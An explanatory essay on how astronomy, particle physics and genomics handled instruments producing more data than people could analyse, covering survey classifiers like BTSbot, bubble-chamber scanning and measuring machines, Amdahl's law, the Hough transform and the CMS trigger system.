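# When instruments record more data than scientists can analyse: astronomy, particle physics and genomics

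## From a recorded signal to a scientific finding

Several times since the 1950s, scientific instruments have begun to record data faster than scientists could analyse it. This happened in particle physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter by smashing particles together. It also happened in astronomy, once electronic cameras could photograph the whole sky every few nights, and in genomics, the study of complete DNA sequences, once sequencing became cheap. The fields responded with hired staff, electronic filters, volunteers and, increasingly, computer programs that sort the data. In each field, machines took over work that people used to do, and there are records of the work that remained. This makes their experience some of the best evidence available on how far artificial intelligence can speed up science.

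### Four steps

All three fields get from a signal to a finding in four steps. In *measurement*, an instrument records a signal. *Analysis* turns the raw record into labelled objects or events, such as a supernova. *Confirmation* tests the label, or a claim based on it, with a further observation or experiment. *Explanation* gives the cause. *Interpretation* covers the last three steps.

A supernova, the explosion of a star, can pass through most of the chain in a day or two. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey camera at Palomar Observatory in California, photographs the sky repeatedly. Software subtracts an older reference image from each new one, and where the remainder is well above the noise (usually five times), it issues an *alert*, an automatic message that something has changed (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025, *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification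 in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*). In 2024 these alerts revealed a new *transient*, an object that appears or brightens and then fades, in a galaxy about 60 million light years away. A program picked it out, and a telescope was taking its *spectrum* about seven minutes after it passed the survey's filter. A spectrum is an object's light split by wavelength, which shows what the object is made of and how far away it is. The spectra confirmed an exploding star, SN 2024jlf, and showed narrow lines of hydrogen, helium and carbon that vanished within two days of the star's first light. In *The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf*, Rehemtulla, Jacobson-Galán and colleagues (2025) compared the lines with simulations from two independent computer codes and concluded that the star had been shedding gas in its last year at 100 to 1,000 times the usual rate for its kind. When people request the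 spectrum, it typically comes about a day after an object passes the filter, and that delay would have put the first spectrum at roughly the time the lines disappeared.

Getting from signal to finding took longer for a set of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the ring near Geneva in which the European laboratory CERN collides protons. Fast electronics and software, the *trigger*, decide which collisions an experiment records. Physicists at CMS, one of the collider's large detectors, were searching data from 2016 to 2018 for new kinds of Higgs boson when they noticed too many pairs of top quarks, the heaviest known elementary particles, at the lowest energy that can produce a pair. The surplus was about 1%, according to CERN Courier's *ATLAS confirms top–antitop excess* (2025). CMS put it at 8.8 picobarns, a unit for how often a kind of collision occurs, with an uncertainty of 1.3.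 That exceeded "five sigma", the field's threshold for claiming a discovery, which chance alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. Physicists at a separate detector, ATLAS, then searched their own data and found 9.0 picobarns, according to CERN's *Elusive romance of top-quark pairs observed at the LHC*. Demina, writing for CMS, describes a further observation of the surplus in collisions that leave a single lepton (an electron or a similar particle). The surplus is therefore strongly confirmed, but its explanation was still open when ATLAS announced its result. The two quarks may briefly bind into a state called toponium, or an unknown particle may be decaying into them, and physicists need difficult calculations of the strong nuclear force to tell which.

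DNA data can go unanalysed for years. Chen, Dawes and colleagues (2024), in *De novo variants in the RNU4-2 snRNA cause a frequent neurodevelopmental syndrome*, searched genomes that a British project had already sequenced, including those of 8,841 people with undiagnosed disorders of brain development. In 46 of these people they found the same change, one extra letter in a tiny gene called *RNU4-2*. None of 33,122 unaffected people in the project had it. The change could have been a sequencing error, so they checked the quality of the data and, for eight people, confirmed the result with an older method, Sanger sequencing. They also found changes in the same short stretch of the gene in patients from other collections, which brought the total to 115. Another team identified the gene independently. *Mutations in the U4 snRNA gene RNU4-2* compares 5,529 patients with 46,401 other people and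 replicates the result in three further collections.

The explanation is that the gene makes part of the spliceosome, the machinery that cuts and rejoins RNA messages before the cell builds proteins from them. In blood from five patients, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 cuts of one abnormal kind, compared with 0.7 in people without the disorder. The evidence was limited, since the sample was small and brain tissue would have been better than blood, but it fitted the known role of that part of the gene.

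In Genomics England's *How has a groundbreaking genomic discovery impacted thousands worldwide*, an American mother says that her son joined a research programme at two, which sequenced his whole genome and found nothing. He was diagnosed at eight. Emma Baple, a clinical geneticist, explains in the same interview that almost eight in ten patients with the condition share the same one-letter change, the sort of pattern that machine errors also produce.

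De Jonghe, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed up the first finding in *Saturation editing of RNU4-2 reveals distinct dominant and recessive disorders*. They built 539 variants of the gene in human cells and measured how each affected the cells' growth. Such experiments help classify a *variant of uncertain significance*, a DNA difference for which there is too little evidence to call it harmful or harmless. This one also revealed damaging changes in other parts of the gene, which cause a second disorder in people who carry two of them. According to the University of Oxford, one patient whose condition this result explained had joined the British project about nine years earlier.

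### Why the data outgrow the analysts

Instrument output can grow exponentially because better electronics and more parallel operation allow each generation of instruments to multiply the output of the one before. Camera sensors and computer chips are made by similar processes, so astronomers got more pixels for their money as chips improved. A sequencing machine reads millions of DNA fragments at once, and a new model can read several times as many without needing several times the staff.

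The number of trained analysts grows more slowly than the data. Each analyst takes years to train, needs a salary, and looks at one image or one variant at a time. Suppose that an instrument's output doubles every two years while the number of analysts grows by 5% a year. After a decade there would be 32 times as much data and about 1.6 times as many analysts, so each would have about 20 times as much data to analyse. These growth rates are invented, but any steady doubling of data would eventually produce the same gap if the number of analysts grew more slowly.

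The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile issued 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026, the first night it sent any (Stanford University, 2026). Groff and Suter (2026), in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*, give 7 million a night as the expected level. Earlier surveys produced between 100,000 and a million. Rubin's images and catalogues will fill hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), more than all previous optical and infrared astronomy combined (Rubin Observatory, 2026). Before Rubin, experts on one supernova survey at Palomar looked over about 50 candidates every night. Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, expected Rubin's nightly data to far exceed what all astronomers together could inspect.

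### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A *bottleneck* is the step in a chain of work that limits the output of the whole chain. If the first step can handle 1,000 items a night, the second 50 and the third 200, the chain produces 50 items a night. Doubling the capacity of the first step only lengthens the queue for the second. Making the second step ten times faster raises the output only fourfold, to 200, because that is all the third step can handle.

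That is the case where all the steps run at once on different items. Where one piece of work has to go through the steps in turn, the formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to show how little a program might gain from extra processors. Let *p* be the share of the total time that goes into the part being accelerated, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the accelerated part shrinks to *p*/*s*. The whole therefore becomes

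1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a job of ten days, nine of them spent on analysis, so that *p* = 0.9. With analysis ten times faster the nine days become 0.9 of a day, the job takes 1.9 days, and the overall gain is about 5.3. With *s* = 100 it is about 9.2. With an unlimited *s* the analysis takes no time at all and the gain is exactly 10, because the tenth day is still there. Already at *s* = 10 that one day, which used to be a tenth of the job, makes up more than half of it.

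The gain is far smaller when the accelerated step was only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a step that takes 20% of a project's time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.235 times faster, and no speed-up of that step could make the project more than 1.25 times faster. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes that programmers therefore have to improve both the part of a program that benefits from more processors and the part that doesn't.

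The law rests on assumptions that real research often breaks. Steps overlap, and a project can go back to an earlier one. The same tool may speed up several steps at once, which raises *p*. The more serious objection, known as Gustafson's law after the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people who get a faster tool rarely do the same job sooner and instead do a bigger job in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, accepts that more agents can get through more routine tasks. A group that still works ten days, with nine of them on analysis, can analyse ten times as much. But the limit returns if each result needs its own share of the tenth day, because that day must then cover ten times as many results. Economists have a more general formula for production with weak links, in which a plentiful input can partly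 make up for a scarce one.

### How a classifier learns, and how it goes wrong

Scientists in all three fields have usually sped up analysis with a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, typically after learning from labelled examples called a *training set*. BTSbot, the classifier used on the supernova above, is one example.

Its developers, Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, collected 839,663 alerts from 19,558 objects. Each alert supplied three small images (the new one, the reference and the difference between them) and 25 numbers, such as the object's brightness so far. The 5,206 objects labelled as positive examples were bright transients outside our galaxy that already had a spectrum. The negative examples included fainter supernovae, stars and galaxy cores that vary in brightness, and 4,402 candidates that human experts had seen but not selected. The developers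 assumed that the experts were right to pass over these candidates, but accepted that a few might be mislabelled.

During training, the program computes a score between 0 and 1 for each alert, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the scores separate the two groups. The developers hold back part of the labelled data and test the finished program on it, because a program can do well on its training data just by memorising it. A classifier can behave unpredictably on data unlike its training set, so the examples have to represent all the data it will be used on. Training also depends on earlier work, since every positive label in BTSbot's training set came from a confirmation that somebody had already obtained.

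A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is an item that it selects wrongly, and a false negative is a right item that it misses. Two measures follow:

- *Purity* is the share of selected items that are right.
- *Completeness* is the share of right items that are selected.

In October 2023 BTSbot selected 296 objects with a purity of 93%, meaning that 93% were genuine transients and about 20 were false positives. Raising a program's cut-off score usually increases purity but lowers completeness, because the program also rejects more genuine transients. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rehemtulla and colleagues wanted few false alarms in automatic requests to telescopes, since each one wastes observing time. They raised the cut-off on an earlier classifier, which separates real changes in the sky from flaws in the images, from 0.3 to 0.7.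 They estimate that this reduced the share of flawed alerts that get through from about 3.6% to 1.6%.

Even an accurate program can have low purity when the things it looks for are rare. Suppose a million alerts contain 100 supernovae, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both supernovae and everything else. It finds 99 of the 100 but also selects about 10,000 other alerts, so its purity is about 1%. In the *RNU4-2* experiment, De Jonghe and colleagues compared their laboratory test with CADD, a program that predicts how harmful a DNA change is. They set the laboratory test's cut-off using control variants they expected to be harmless, and the test then caught all 12 one-letter substitutions known to cause the first disorder. For CADD, they chose the cut-off that would catch the same 12. Of 346 substitutions seen in the general population, CADD flagged 195 and the laboratory test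 66. Those 66 may not all be errors, because the researchers think they impair the gene without causing that disorder in the people who carry them. Whether they count as false positives depends on whether the aim is to find variants that impair the gene or only those that cause the disorder.

Completeness is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires a list, from another source, of the items that should have been found. For the program that found SN 2024jlf, the developers used catalogues that other surveys and human experts had compiled. Most of the misses they identified were in galaxies absent from the program's reference list. A supernova missing from both the program's results and the catalogues would not be counted.

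A classifier with good purity and completeness can remove most of the human labour from one step. Amdahl's law then gives the maximum speedup for the whole chain, provided the durations of the other steps are known. In practice, nobody knew them in advance, and the other steps also changed as the volume of data grew. We therefore need the history of each field to learn which step becomes the slowest when machines take over another.

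## Photographic plates and bubble-chamber film, 1880s to 1970s: analysis by hired scanners

In the 1880s, astronomers were already photographing more stars than they could easily classify. At the Harvard College Observatory, Edward Pickering put a thin prism in front of a telescope's lens, which spread the light of every star in view into a small spectrum. A single glass plate could hold the spectra of hundreds of stars. Pickering hired women to classify them, for less pay than men received. Williamina Fleming classified most of the roughly 10,000 stars in the observatory's catalogue of 1890. Between 1911 and 1915, Annie Jump Cannon classified 225,300 for its successor, the *Henry Draper Catalogue*. She examined each spectrum through a magnifying glass, judged from its pattern of dark lines which of a handful of classes it belonged to, and called out the letter to an assistant, who wrote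 it down. At her fastest she classified about three stars a minute. The last volume did not appear until 1924, partly because the catalogue also had to give each star's position and brightness.

A few dozen people could keep up with the plates because each star took seconds. In the 1950s, particle physicists began producing photographs that could each take a trained person a day to analyse.

### Tracks in liquid hydrogen

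The photographs came from the bubble chamber, which the physicist Donald Glaser invented in 1952. It is a tank of hot liquid kept from boiling by pressure. Just before a burst of particles arrives, a piston lowers the pressure. For a moment the liquid is hot enough to boil but has not yet started, and a charged particle passing through it leaves a trail of tiny bubbles. Cameras photograph the trail from several angles, and the pressure rises again. A chamber at Berkeley, in California, could repeat this cycle every six seconds.

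A magnet around the chamber bends the tracks, and most of the information is in the curves. *On the Analysis of Bubble Chamber Tracks*, which Bradner and Solmitz wrote for a 1958 United Nations conference, lists what physicists can learn from a track. Its curvature gives the particle's momentum, and the direction of the curve shows whether the charge is positive or negative. The number of bubbles per centimetre depends on the particle's speed. Momentum and speed together give the mass, which identifies the particle. Neutral particles leave no track, but they can decay into two charged ones, whose tracks form a V with no track leading to it.

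The Berkeley group, under the physicist Luis Alvarez, was most interested in "strange" particles, which lived far longer than theory predicted. A pion (a light particle that accelerators produce in large numbers) could hit a proton in liquid hydrogen and create two neutral strange particles. In the photograph, the pion's track stopped, and two Vs a little further on pointed back to where it ended.

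### The data-rate bottleneck

Before bubble chambers, physicists photographed particle tracks in cloud chambers, where droplets form in a gas. Collisions were rare in the thin gas, and physicists measured them by projecting the photographs back into three dimensions and tracing the tracks by hand. The two cloud-chamber groups that Alvarez knew best averaged one or two measured events a day, counting the time spent both taking the pictures and tracing them.

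The liquid in a bubble chamber is much denser than the gas in a cloud chamber, so collisions are far more common. Bradner and Solmitz gave the example of a chamber 25 centimetres across, with 30 pions in each burst. In 24 hours it would record about 14,000 collisions, of which about 200 would produce strange particles. Each of those 200 would take about a day to analyse by cloud-chamber methods, so one day of running would keep a physicist busy for most of a year, even if the physicist ignored all the other collisions.

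In the spring of 1955 Alvarez asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for money to build a hydrogen chamber 72 inches long. The largest then in operation was his own 4-inch chamber. Most physicists thought that track chambers were good for exploring but could never supply enough events for reliable statistics. Alvarez (1966) recalled in *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers* that he was sure the project had no chance of approval unless he could point to a technique "that might solve the data-rate bottleneck". He therefore included in the proposal a machine for measuring film and a plan for computers to do the calculations. He had learned about automatic tracking from his wartime work on radar, and he had seen an early computer at Los Alamos. The Commission granted $2.5 million, and the chamber first ran in March 1959.

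### From photograph to particle

First, a scanner went frame by frame through film projected onto a table and recorded on a form every event of the types listed in the experiment's instructions. In 1963 this took about a minute for each "triad", the set of three photographs of one burst. Typists punched the data from the forms onto cards, and a computer merged them into a master list.

At first the physicists did the scanning themselves. In his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, Alvarez (1969) describes how in 1956 they noticed negative particles that stopped in the hydrogen and seemed to give off a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, always with about the same energy. The two tracks were often several millimetres apart. The physicists had overlooked many such pairs because nobody had seen one before and they took the tracks to be unrelated. The stopped particles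 were themselves muons, and each had pulled two hydrogen nuclei so close together that they fused. A hired scanner with a list of event types might well have missed them too. For this reason, Bradner and Solmitz wanted trained physicists to keep looking at the pictures. Their scanners handed "peculiar" events to a physicist and filed a print in an album called the "Zoo" book.

Next, a physicist or a specially trained technician sketched the event, numbered its tracks and noted which particles might have made them. The sketch went with the film to a projector nicknamed the Franckenstein after Jack Franck, who designed it with Hugh Bradner. Physicists called the work at this machine measuring, but it was part of the analysis because the cameras had already recorded the signal.

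The operator used a joystick to move the film until a track lay under a cross-hair. A servo, an electronic circuit that steered the film holder, then locked onto the track and kept it centred while the operator moved along it. About once a second the operator pressed a button to record the position on punched cards or paper tape. The operator repeated this for each track in at least two of the views, and also recorded reference marks whose positions in the chamber were known. A bubble's image on the film was about 0.04 millimetres wide, and the machine had to find the middle of a row of bubbles to within about a tenth of that width.

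Two computer programs took over from there. PANG combined the views into a curve in three dimensions and calculated the momentum and direction at each end of the track, with their uncertainties. KICK then tested the possible identities. Energy and momentum must be the same before and after a collision, but measured values never balance exactly. For each set of identities, KICK looked for the smallest adjustments that would make them balance, and scored the result with

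χ² = the sum, over all measured quantities, of ((adjusted value − measured value) / uncertainty)².

A low score meant that the proposed particle identities were plausible. When a pion hits a proton and two charged tracks emerge, for example, the pion and the proton may be the only particles produced. There may also be an unseen neutral pion, or the positive track may be a pion and the unseen particle a neutron. The missing energy and momentum give the mass of whatever escaped, which is usually enough to identify the particles. If more than one set of identities gave a low score, a physicist had to choose between them.

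Before KICK, physicists did this adjustment by hand, moving points on a drawing of a sphere, and an experienced physicist could solve only a few problems a day. While the group was writing the core of the program, a respected visitor saw the pile of unanalysed printouts and told Alvarez he was foolish not to have everyone analyse them by hand. Alvarez expected to get more physics over the following years by finishing the program, and the group's later output supports his judgment.

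### Ten minutes per event

By 1959 the group had enough experience with its 15-inch chamber to time the work. Rosenfeld reported in *Digital Computer Analysis of Data from Hydrogen Bubble Chambers at Berkeley* that an event with six tracks took about ten minutes on the Franckenstein, with the servo running for only about two. The operator spent the other eight advancing the film, reading the sketch, entering data and measuring reference marks.

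By Amdahl's law, a tracker that worked instantly would have saved two minutes in ten, making the work 1.25 times faster (1 / 0.8, with *p* = 0.2 and an unlimited *s*). Eliminating the eight minutes of chores without changing the tracker would have made the work five times faster. Rosenfeld recognised the problem eight years before Amdahl presented the formula. He wrote that the group had given much more attention to "the main problem than to the chores", and he hoped that within a year or so the tracking itself would be the limit.

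The operators' ten minutes of measuring were only part of the analysis. Bradner and Solmitz reported that a good operator averaged ten events in a routine two-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes. The computer then needed 2 to 5 minutes per event, and a physicist took 10 to 30 minutes to study the output. If the three steps took 12, 3 and 20 minutes, even instant measuring would have cut the total only from 35 minutes to 23, making analysis about 1.5 times faster. Bradner and Solmitz named the physicist's examination of the output as the bottleneck. By 1959 KICK was doing much of that work, but when asked whether physicists were now the limit, Rosenfeld guessed that they would soon be "snowed under" with doubtful events.

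Many of the doubtful events resulted from measurement errors. In 5% to 10% of events, operators made a mistake that PANG detected, such as measuring the wrong reference mark. In a sample of 600 simple collisions, about 60 failed in KICK, mostly because they were hard to measure, for instance when there was frost on the chamber window. After careful remeasurement, all but six of the 60 gave a good fit.

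The 72-inch chamber greatly increased the scale of this work. In the 12 months before the accelerator shut down in June 1962, it produced a million triads. *Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data* (Humphrey and Rosenfeld, 1963) reports that about 100 physicists and technicians recorded some 200,000 interesting events and measured about 100,000 of them. That is about four measured events per person per working day, whereas entire cloud-chamber groups had measured one or two a day. Only about half of the measurements reached publication. The rest failed, came from the wrong part of the chamber, or fitted no hypothesis of interest.

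The Franckensteins still measured about six events an hour each in 1963, although by then they moved the film to the right frame automatically. The comparison with 1959 is loose, because the 1963 film came from a larger chamber. Scanning a million triads once, at a minute each, takes about 16,700 hours, as does measuring 100,000 events at ten minutes each. Scanners usually went through the film at least twice, so measuring took no more than a third of the total scanning and measuring time. If measuring had taken no time, the same hours of work would therefore have yielded at most 1.5 times as many events from similar film.

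### What the new machines automated

Humphrey and Rosenfeld expected that once faster machines made measuring easy, physicists would also measure the common types of event they had been skipping. They therefore assumed that the same million triads would supply a million measured events. Gustafson made the same argument against Amdahl's law a quarter of a century later. Humphrey and Rosenfeld then estimated what each competing system would need to do the job in a year, and warned that the figures for the newest machines could be wrong by half.

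| System | What people still did | Machines needed | Scanning and measuring staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franckenstein | Found the events and steered along every track | 30, plus 3 scanning tables | 99 |
| SMP | Found the events and moved a small window roughly along each track | 12 | 36 |
| Flying-spot digitiser | Found the events and marked a few rough points on each track | 1, plus 8 scanning tables | 24, plus one operator per shift |
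| PEPR (planned) | Ran the machine | 1 | One operator per shift |

The Scanning and Measuring Projector, or SMP, let one person find an event and measure it at the same table. *The Scanning and Measuring Projector* (Munson, 1963) describes how the operator slides a window about 6 millimetres wide along the projected track. Beneath it, a spinning periscope swings that patch of the image in a circle over an opaque plate with a tiny clear hole at every centimetre. When the dark image of a bubble passes over a hole, less light comes through. The computer then calculates the bubble's position from the difference between the hole's position and the distance the periscope has shifted the image. The operator only has to keep the track inside the window. If something looks wrong, the computer prints a correction on a typewriter while the film is still in place.

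In the flying-spot digitiser, which Paul Hough and Brian Powell conceived at CERN, a spinning disk with slits moves a tiny spot of light across the film line by line. Whenever a bubble dims the light, the machine sends a coordinate to the computer. Each picture yields 15,000 to 40,000 coordinates. Hough's *Fast Analysis System for Bubble Chamber Data* (1963) describes a system in which a human scanner still shows the computer where to look, by marking three rough points on each track. The computer draws a circle through the points and keeps only the coordinates within a narrow band around it, called a road.

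PEPR, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed to work without human scanners, had a cathode-ray tube as its light source that could draw short lines at any angle on the film. The machine would search small squares of the film for pieces of track, follow each piece in both directions until it ended or met another, and then measure the relevant tracks.

The group at Berkeley got most of its growth from another machine, the Spiral Reader. The operator centred it on the point where an event's tracks met, and a slit spiralled outwards, recording everything it crossed. A program then picked out the tracks that came from the centre, and succeeded without help on more than 90% of them. By 1966 an operator measured about 100 events an hour. But Alvarez calculated that the group measured only about five events for each hour worked by all its scanning and measuring employees, compared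 with one in 1960. Most of these employees were scanning film, supervising, or making sure that the right film was ready, rather than operating a measuring machine.

Alvarez reckoned that measuring still limited the group's output. The Spiral Reader took about ten seconds for each view of an event, and cutting one second would raise output by 8% or 9%. That was about ten more events an hour, as many as a good conventional machine produced with four operators to run it full time. The gain fell short of 10% because faster measuring required more scanners to supply it. The group had already shut down its five SMPs because it could no longer spare people to run them. Alvarez estimated that reaching a million events a year by adding Franckensteins would have required about 1,000 employees. By January 1969 the group was measuring at a rate of 1.5 million events a year, with only a modest increase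 in staff.

Alvarez used the same reasoning against the flying-spot digitiser. Its developers at Berkeley quoted how fast it could process events, but the number of events depended only on how fast people could mark the roads. He argued that a faster digitiser would add nothing. Alvarez was promoting a rival machine, but his point about the bottleneck does not depend on which machine was better.

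### The Hough transform

To do without human roads, a computer has to work out which of thousands of dots lie on the same track. Checking every pair is slow, since even 1,000 dots make almost 500,000 pairs. Hough devised a quicker way for bubble-chamber pictures and patented it in 1962. It works as follows:

1. Cut the picture into areas so small that even a curved track is almost straight inside each one. A straight line has the equation *y* = *mx* + *b*, where *m* is its slope and *b* is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis.
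2. For each dot, find all the lines that could pass through it. They satisfy *b* = *y* − *mx*, so a single dot in the picture becomes a whole line on a second graph, which has *m* on one axis and *b* on the other.
3. Divide the second graph into cells, and add one to the count of every cell that the line crosses.
4. When all the dots are done, pick the cells with the highest counts. Each gives the slope and height of a line that many dots share.

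Three dots at (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7) become the lines *b* = 3 − *m*, *b* = 5 − 2*m* and *b* = 7 − 3*m* on the second graph. All three lines give *b* = 1 at *m* = 2, so that cell gets three votes, and the dots lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1. A stray dot at (2, 1) gives *b* = −3 at *m* = 2, so it adds no vote to that cell. A missing bubble lowers the count by one but does not hide the track.

The method works poorly for very steep lines because their slopes approach infinity. In 1972 Richard Duda and Peter Hart replaced slope and height with an angle and a distance, which stay within a limited range, and programmers still use that version to find lines in images.

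After finding lines, a scanning program must match the tracks across three views, find the points where they meet, and decide whether the event is worth keeping. In 1963 Humphrey and Rosenfeld guessed that within a few years machines would scan and measure millions of sets of three views annually. In 1966 Alvarez did not believe that either PEPR or the digitiser was routinely finding tracks without human guidance, and he doubted that automatic scanning would come soon enough to matter to the physics of the day. He also thought it a poor use of effort, because people were so good at the task. An astronomer had discovered Pluto by flicking between two photographs of the same stars and spotting the one dot that moved among hundreds of thousands.

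He was right for about a decade. Automated analysis had replaced many of the scanning teams by the late 1970s, according to *Old data, new insights* (2025), an article from STFC, Britain's research council for particle physics.

### Particles too short-lived to leave a track

The large number of events let physicists detect particles that left no tracks, a use nobody had foreseen when the group designed its chambers. In 1960 two graduate students, Stanley Wojcicki and William Graziano, were studying collisions that produced a positive pion, a negative pion and a neutral strange particle, the lambda. Many of the pions had nearly the same energy, rather than the smooth range of energies expected if the three particles had simply flown apart. Pions have the same energy when each recoils from one other object of fixed mass, so the lambda and the other pion must have begun as a single particle,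 with a mass of about 1,385 MeV (a proton's is 938). It lived for around 10⁻²³ seconds, far too briefly to leave a track, so physicists could detect it only as a peak in a graph of many events.

The group found two more such "resonances" before the end of 1960, and others followed, some of them in film that Berkeley had lent to other universities. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had independently proposed a family of particles with equal steps in mass, and the discovery of a resonance at 1,530 MeV helped to establish their theory. The first two members were at 1,238 and 1,385 MeV, so the theory predicted the next at 1,532. It also predicted a last member, which physicists at Brookhaven, in New York State, found in their own bubble chamber less than two years later.

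Peaks in graphs can also arise by chance, and physicists had many more peaks to judge once a program could print hundreds of graphs for each experiment. In a test Alvarez suggested, a program called GAME drew 100 graphs with the same number of events as the real one, but based on a smooth curve with no new particle in it. Colleagues looked through all the graphs, without being told which was real, and voted on which peaks looked significant. The first physicist to try the test had been confident of his discovery, but he picked two of the fakes as significant and dismissed his own graph.

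Alvarez received the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering the resonances and for the techniques used to find them. In his *Award ceremony speech*, von Friesen credited the measuring instruments as well as the chamber, and attributed almost every discovery in the field to methods that Alvarez originated.

### Film that nobody analysed

The machines never became fast enough to analyse all the film. In January 1963 Hough estimated that physicists could take interesting photographs 10 to 100 times faster than they could analyse them. Chambers later produced up to 300,000 images a week, and STFC says that some of the data, though not how much, went unanalysed because the work needed so many people and so much money. At three images and one minute of scanning per burst, going through one such week's film once would take about 1,700 hours, a week's work for more than 40 people.

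Laboratories threw away most bubble-chamber film after using it. In 2020 Andy Chisholm, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, began a project to digitise what is left, mainly for teaching. He has collected reels from institutions around Britain. A motor draws the film over a light box while a camera photographs each frame, and the apparatus can process 2,400 frames a day, up from 48 with a commercial scanner. By August 2025 the project had digitised 7,800 images from a two-metre chamber at CERN.

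Copying the film is now easier than analysing it. To calculate a particle's momentum from its track, Chisholm has to know exactly how light travelled from the bubbles to the camera, through liquid and thick glass. He built a simulation of the light's path from technical documents that CERN's archivists found. His software still cannot find the tracks automatically, so people have to trace them by hand, as they did in the 1950s. He hopes to train a machine-learning program to do it. Some of the frames may never have been looked at, and STFC thinks there is a slim chance that they hold something physicists missed.

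### Detectors without film

Physicists removed the need for scanning by replacing photographs with electronic detectors. In 1968 Georges Charpak and his colleagues at CERN built a detector from a row of fine parallel wires in a gas. A charged particle knocks electrons out of the gas atoms, and the electrons move to the nearest wire and produce an electrical pulse. Each wire has its own amplifier, so a computer receives the positions directly, with no film to develop, scan or measure. Several layers of wires record a whole track.

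A bubble chamber took one picture every few seconds, whereas a single wire in an electronic detector could register many thousands of particles a second. Electronic detectors had largely replaced bubble chambers by the mid-1980s, when CERN closed its last large one. They detected so many collisions that physicists could no longer store data on them all and had to use electronics to choose which to record.

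## Collider triggers, 1970s to 2026: discarding most data before anyone sees it

A bubble chamber photographed whatever happened in each burst of particles, and scanners searched the photographs for interesting events afterwards. Electronic detectors let physicists select events before a computer stored them, because the pulses from a wire chamber arrive within about a microsecond, soon enough for a fast circuit to test them.

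Colliders made this kind of test unavoidable. CERN opened the first proton collider, the Intersecting Storage Rings, in 1971. Its two beams circulated for hours and collided continuously, producing far more collisions than the computers of the time could record. The collisions physicists most wanted were also extremely rare. In late 1982 about a billion collisions took place inside UA1, a detector at a later CERN collider. The trigger kept about a million, and among these physicists found fewer than ten W bosons, particles that carry the weak nuclear force. That was enough to announce the particle's discovery.

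Other instruments have since begun to produce more data than they can record. Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* that data rates are rising from gigabytes to hundreds of terabytes a second, and that recording everything is no longer technically or economically feasible.

A trigger does some of the analysis before the experiment stores the measurement, so its mistakes are permanent. Physicists can still search old bubble-chamber film for particles that the scanners overlooked, but they cannot re-examine a collision that a trigger rejected.

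### From 40 million crossings to 1,000 events

Protons travel around the Large Hadron Collider in bunches. Each bunch completes 11,245 laps a second, and the ring has 3,564 slots for bunches, 25 billionths of a second apart. Multiplying laps by slots gives the usual figure of 40 million crossings a second, but some slots stay empty, so the real maximum is nearly 30 million. In the running period that began in 2022, about 50 pairs of protons collide on average each time two bunches cross. The detector therefore receives over a billion collisions a second, of which roughly one in a billion makes a Higgs boson.

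Physicists call the stored record of a crossing an "event". In 2018 the CMS experiment saved about 1,000 events a second in its standard data, at about a megabyte each. Saving all 30 million crossings a second at that size would produce 30 terabytes a second, or about 2.6 million terabytes in a day of continuous collisions.

CMS first selects events with the level-1 trigger, a set of custom circuit boards. The boards carry FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They receive coarse data from the muon detectors and from the calorimeters, which absorb particles to measure their energy. They receive no data from the tracker, which records the paths of charged particles. The boards use these data to assemble rough candidates for electrons, photons, muons and jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon), and add up the energy in the event. A final board, the global trigger,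 compares the results with a list of conditions, such as two muons above a certain momentum. In 2024 the list held 141 purpose-built conditions, and an event needed to satisfy only one.

All this takes about 4 microseconds, during which another 160 slots go by. The detector's electronics queue the full data for each crossing until the decision on it arrives. The boards process many crossings at once, each at a different stage.

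Events that pass go to the high-level trigger, a farm of ordinary processors and, since 2022, graphics chips. Its software has the complete data, including the tracks, and runs a faster version of the reconstruction that CMS later uses for its final results. In 2018 the software could spend an average of 600 milliseconds on each event. With 100,000 events arriving each second, the farm had to work on about 60,000 at a time.

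| Stage, with 2018 rates | Events in per second | Events out per second | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 trigger | About 30 million | About 100,000 | 0.33%, or 1 in 300 |
| High-level trigger, standard data | About 100,000 | About 1,000 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Both together | About 30 million | About 1,000 | 0.003%, or 1 in 30,000 |

Physicists often say that level 1 rejects 99.75% of events, but that figure counts all 40 million slots, including the empty ones. The rates of accepted events have risen since 2018. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports up to 110,000 events a second after level 1 and a few thousand a second in the main data sets after the software stage.

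### What sets the limits

*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes the different limits of the two stages. At level 1, the limit is the detector's electronics, which can send out the full data for only about 100,000 events a second. Above that rate, they lose data because they are still processing one event when the next arrives. Faster computers would not help, because the limit is part of the detector's design.

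The limits on the software stage are more flexible. The buffer at the experiment and the link to CERN's main site limit how many megabytes CMS can save each second, so it can save more events if each is smaller. CERN's computers start reconstructing the standard data in full about 48 hours after the collisions, once the calibrations are ready, and can keep up with a few thousand events a second. The collaboration considers disk and tape space less of a constraint because disks are cheaper than processors.

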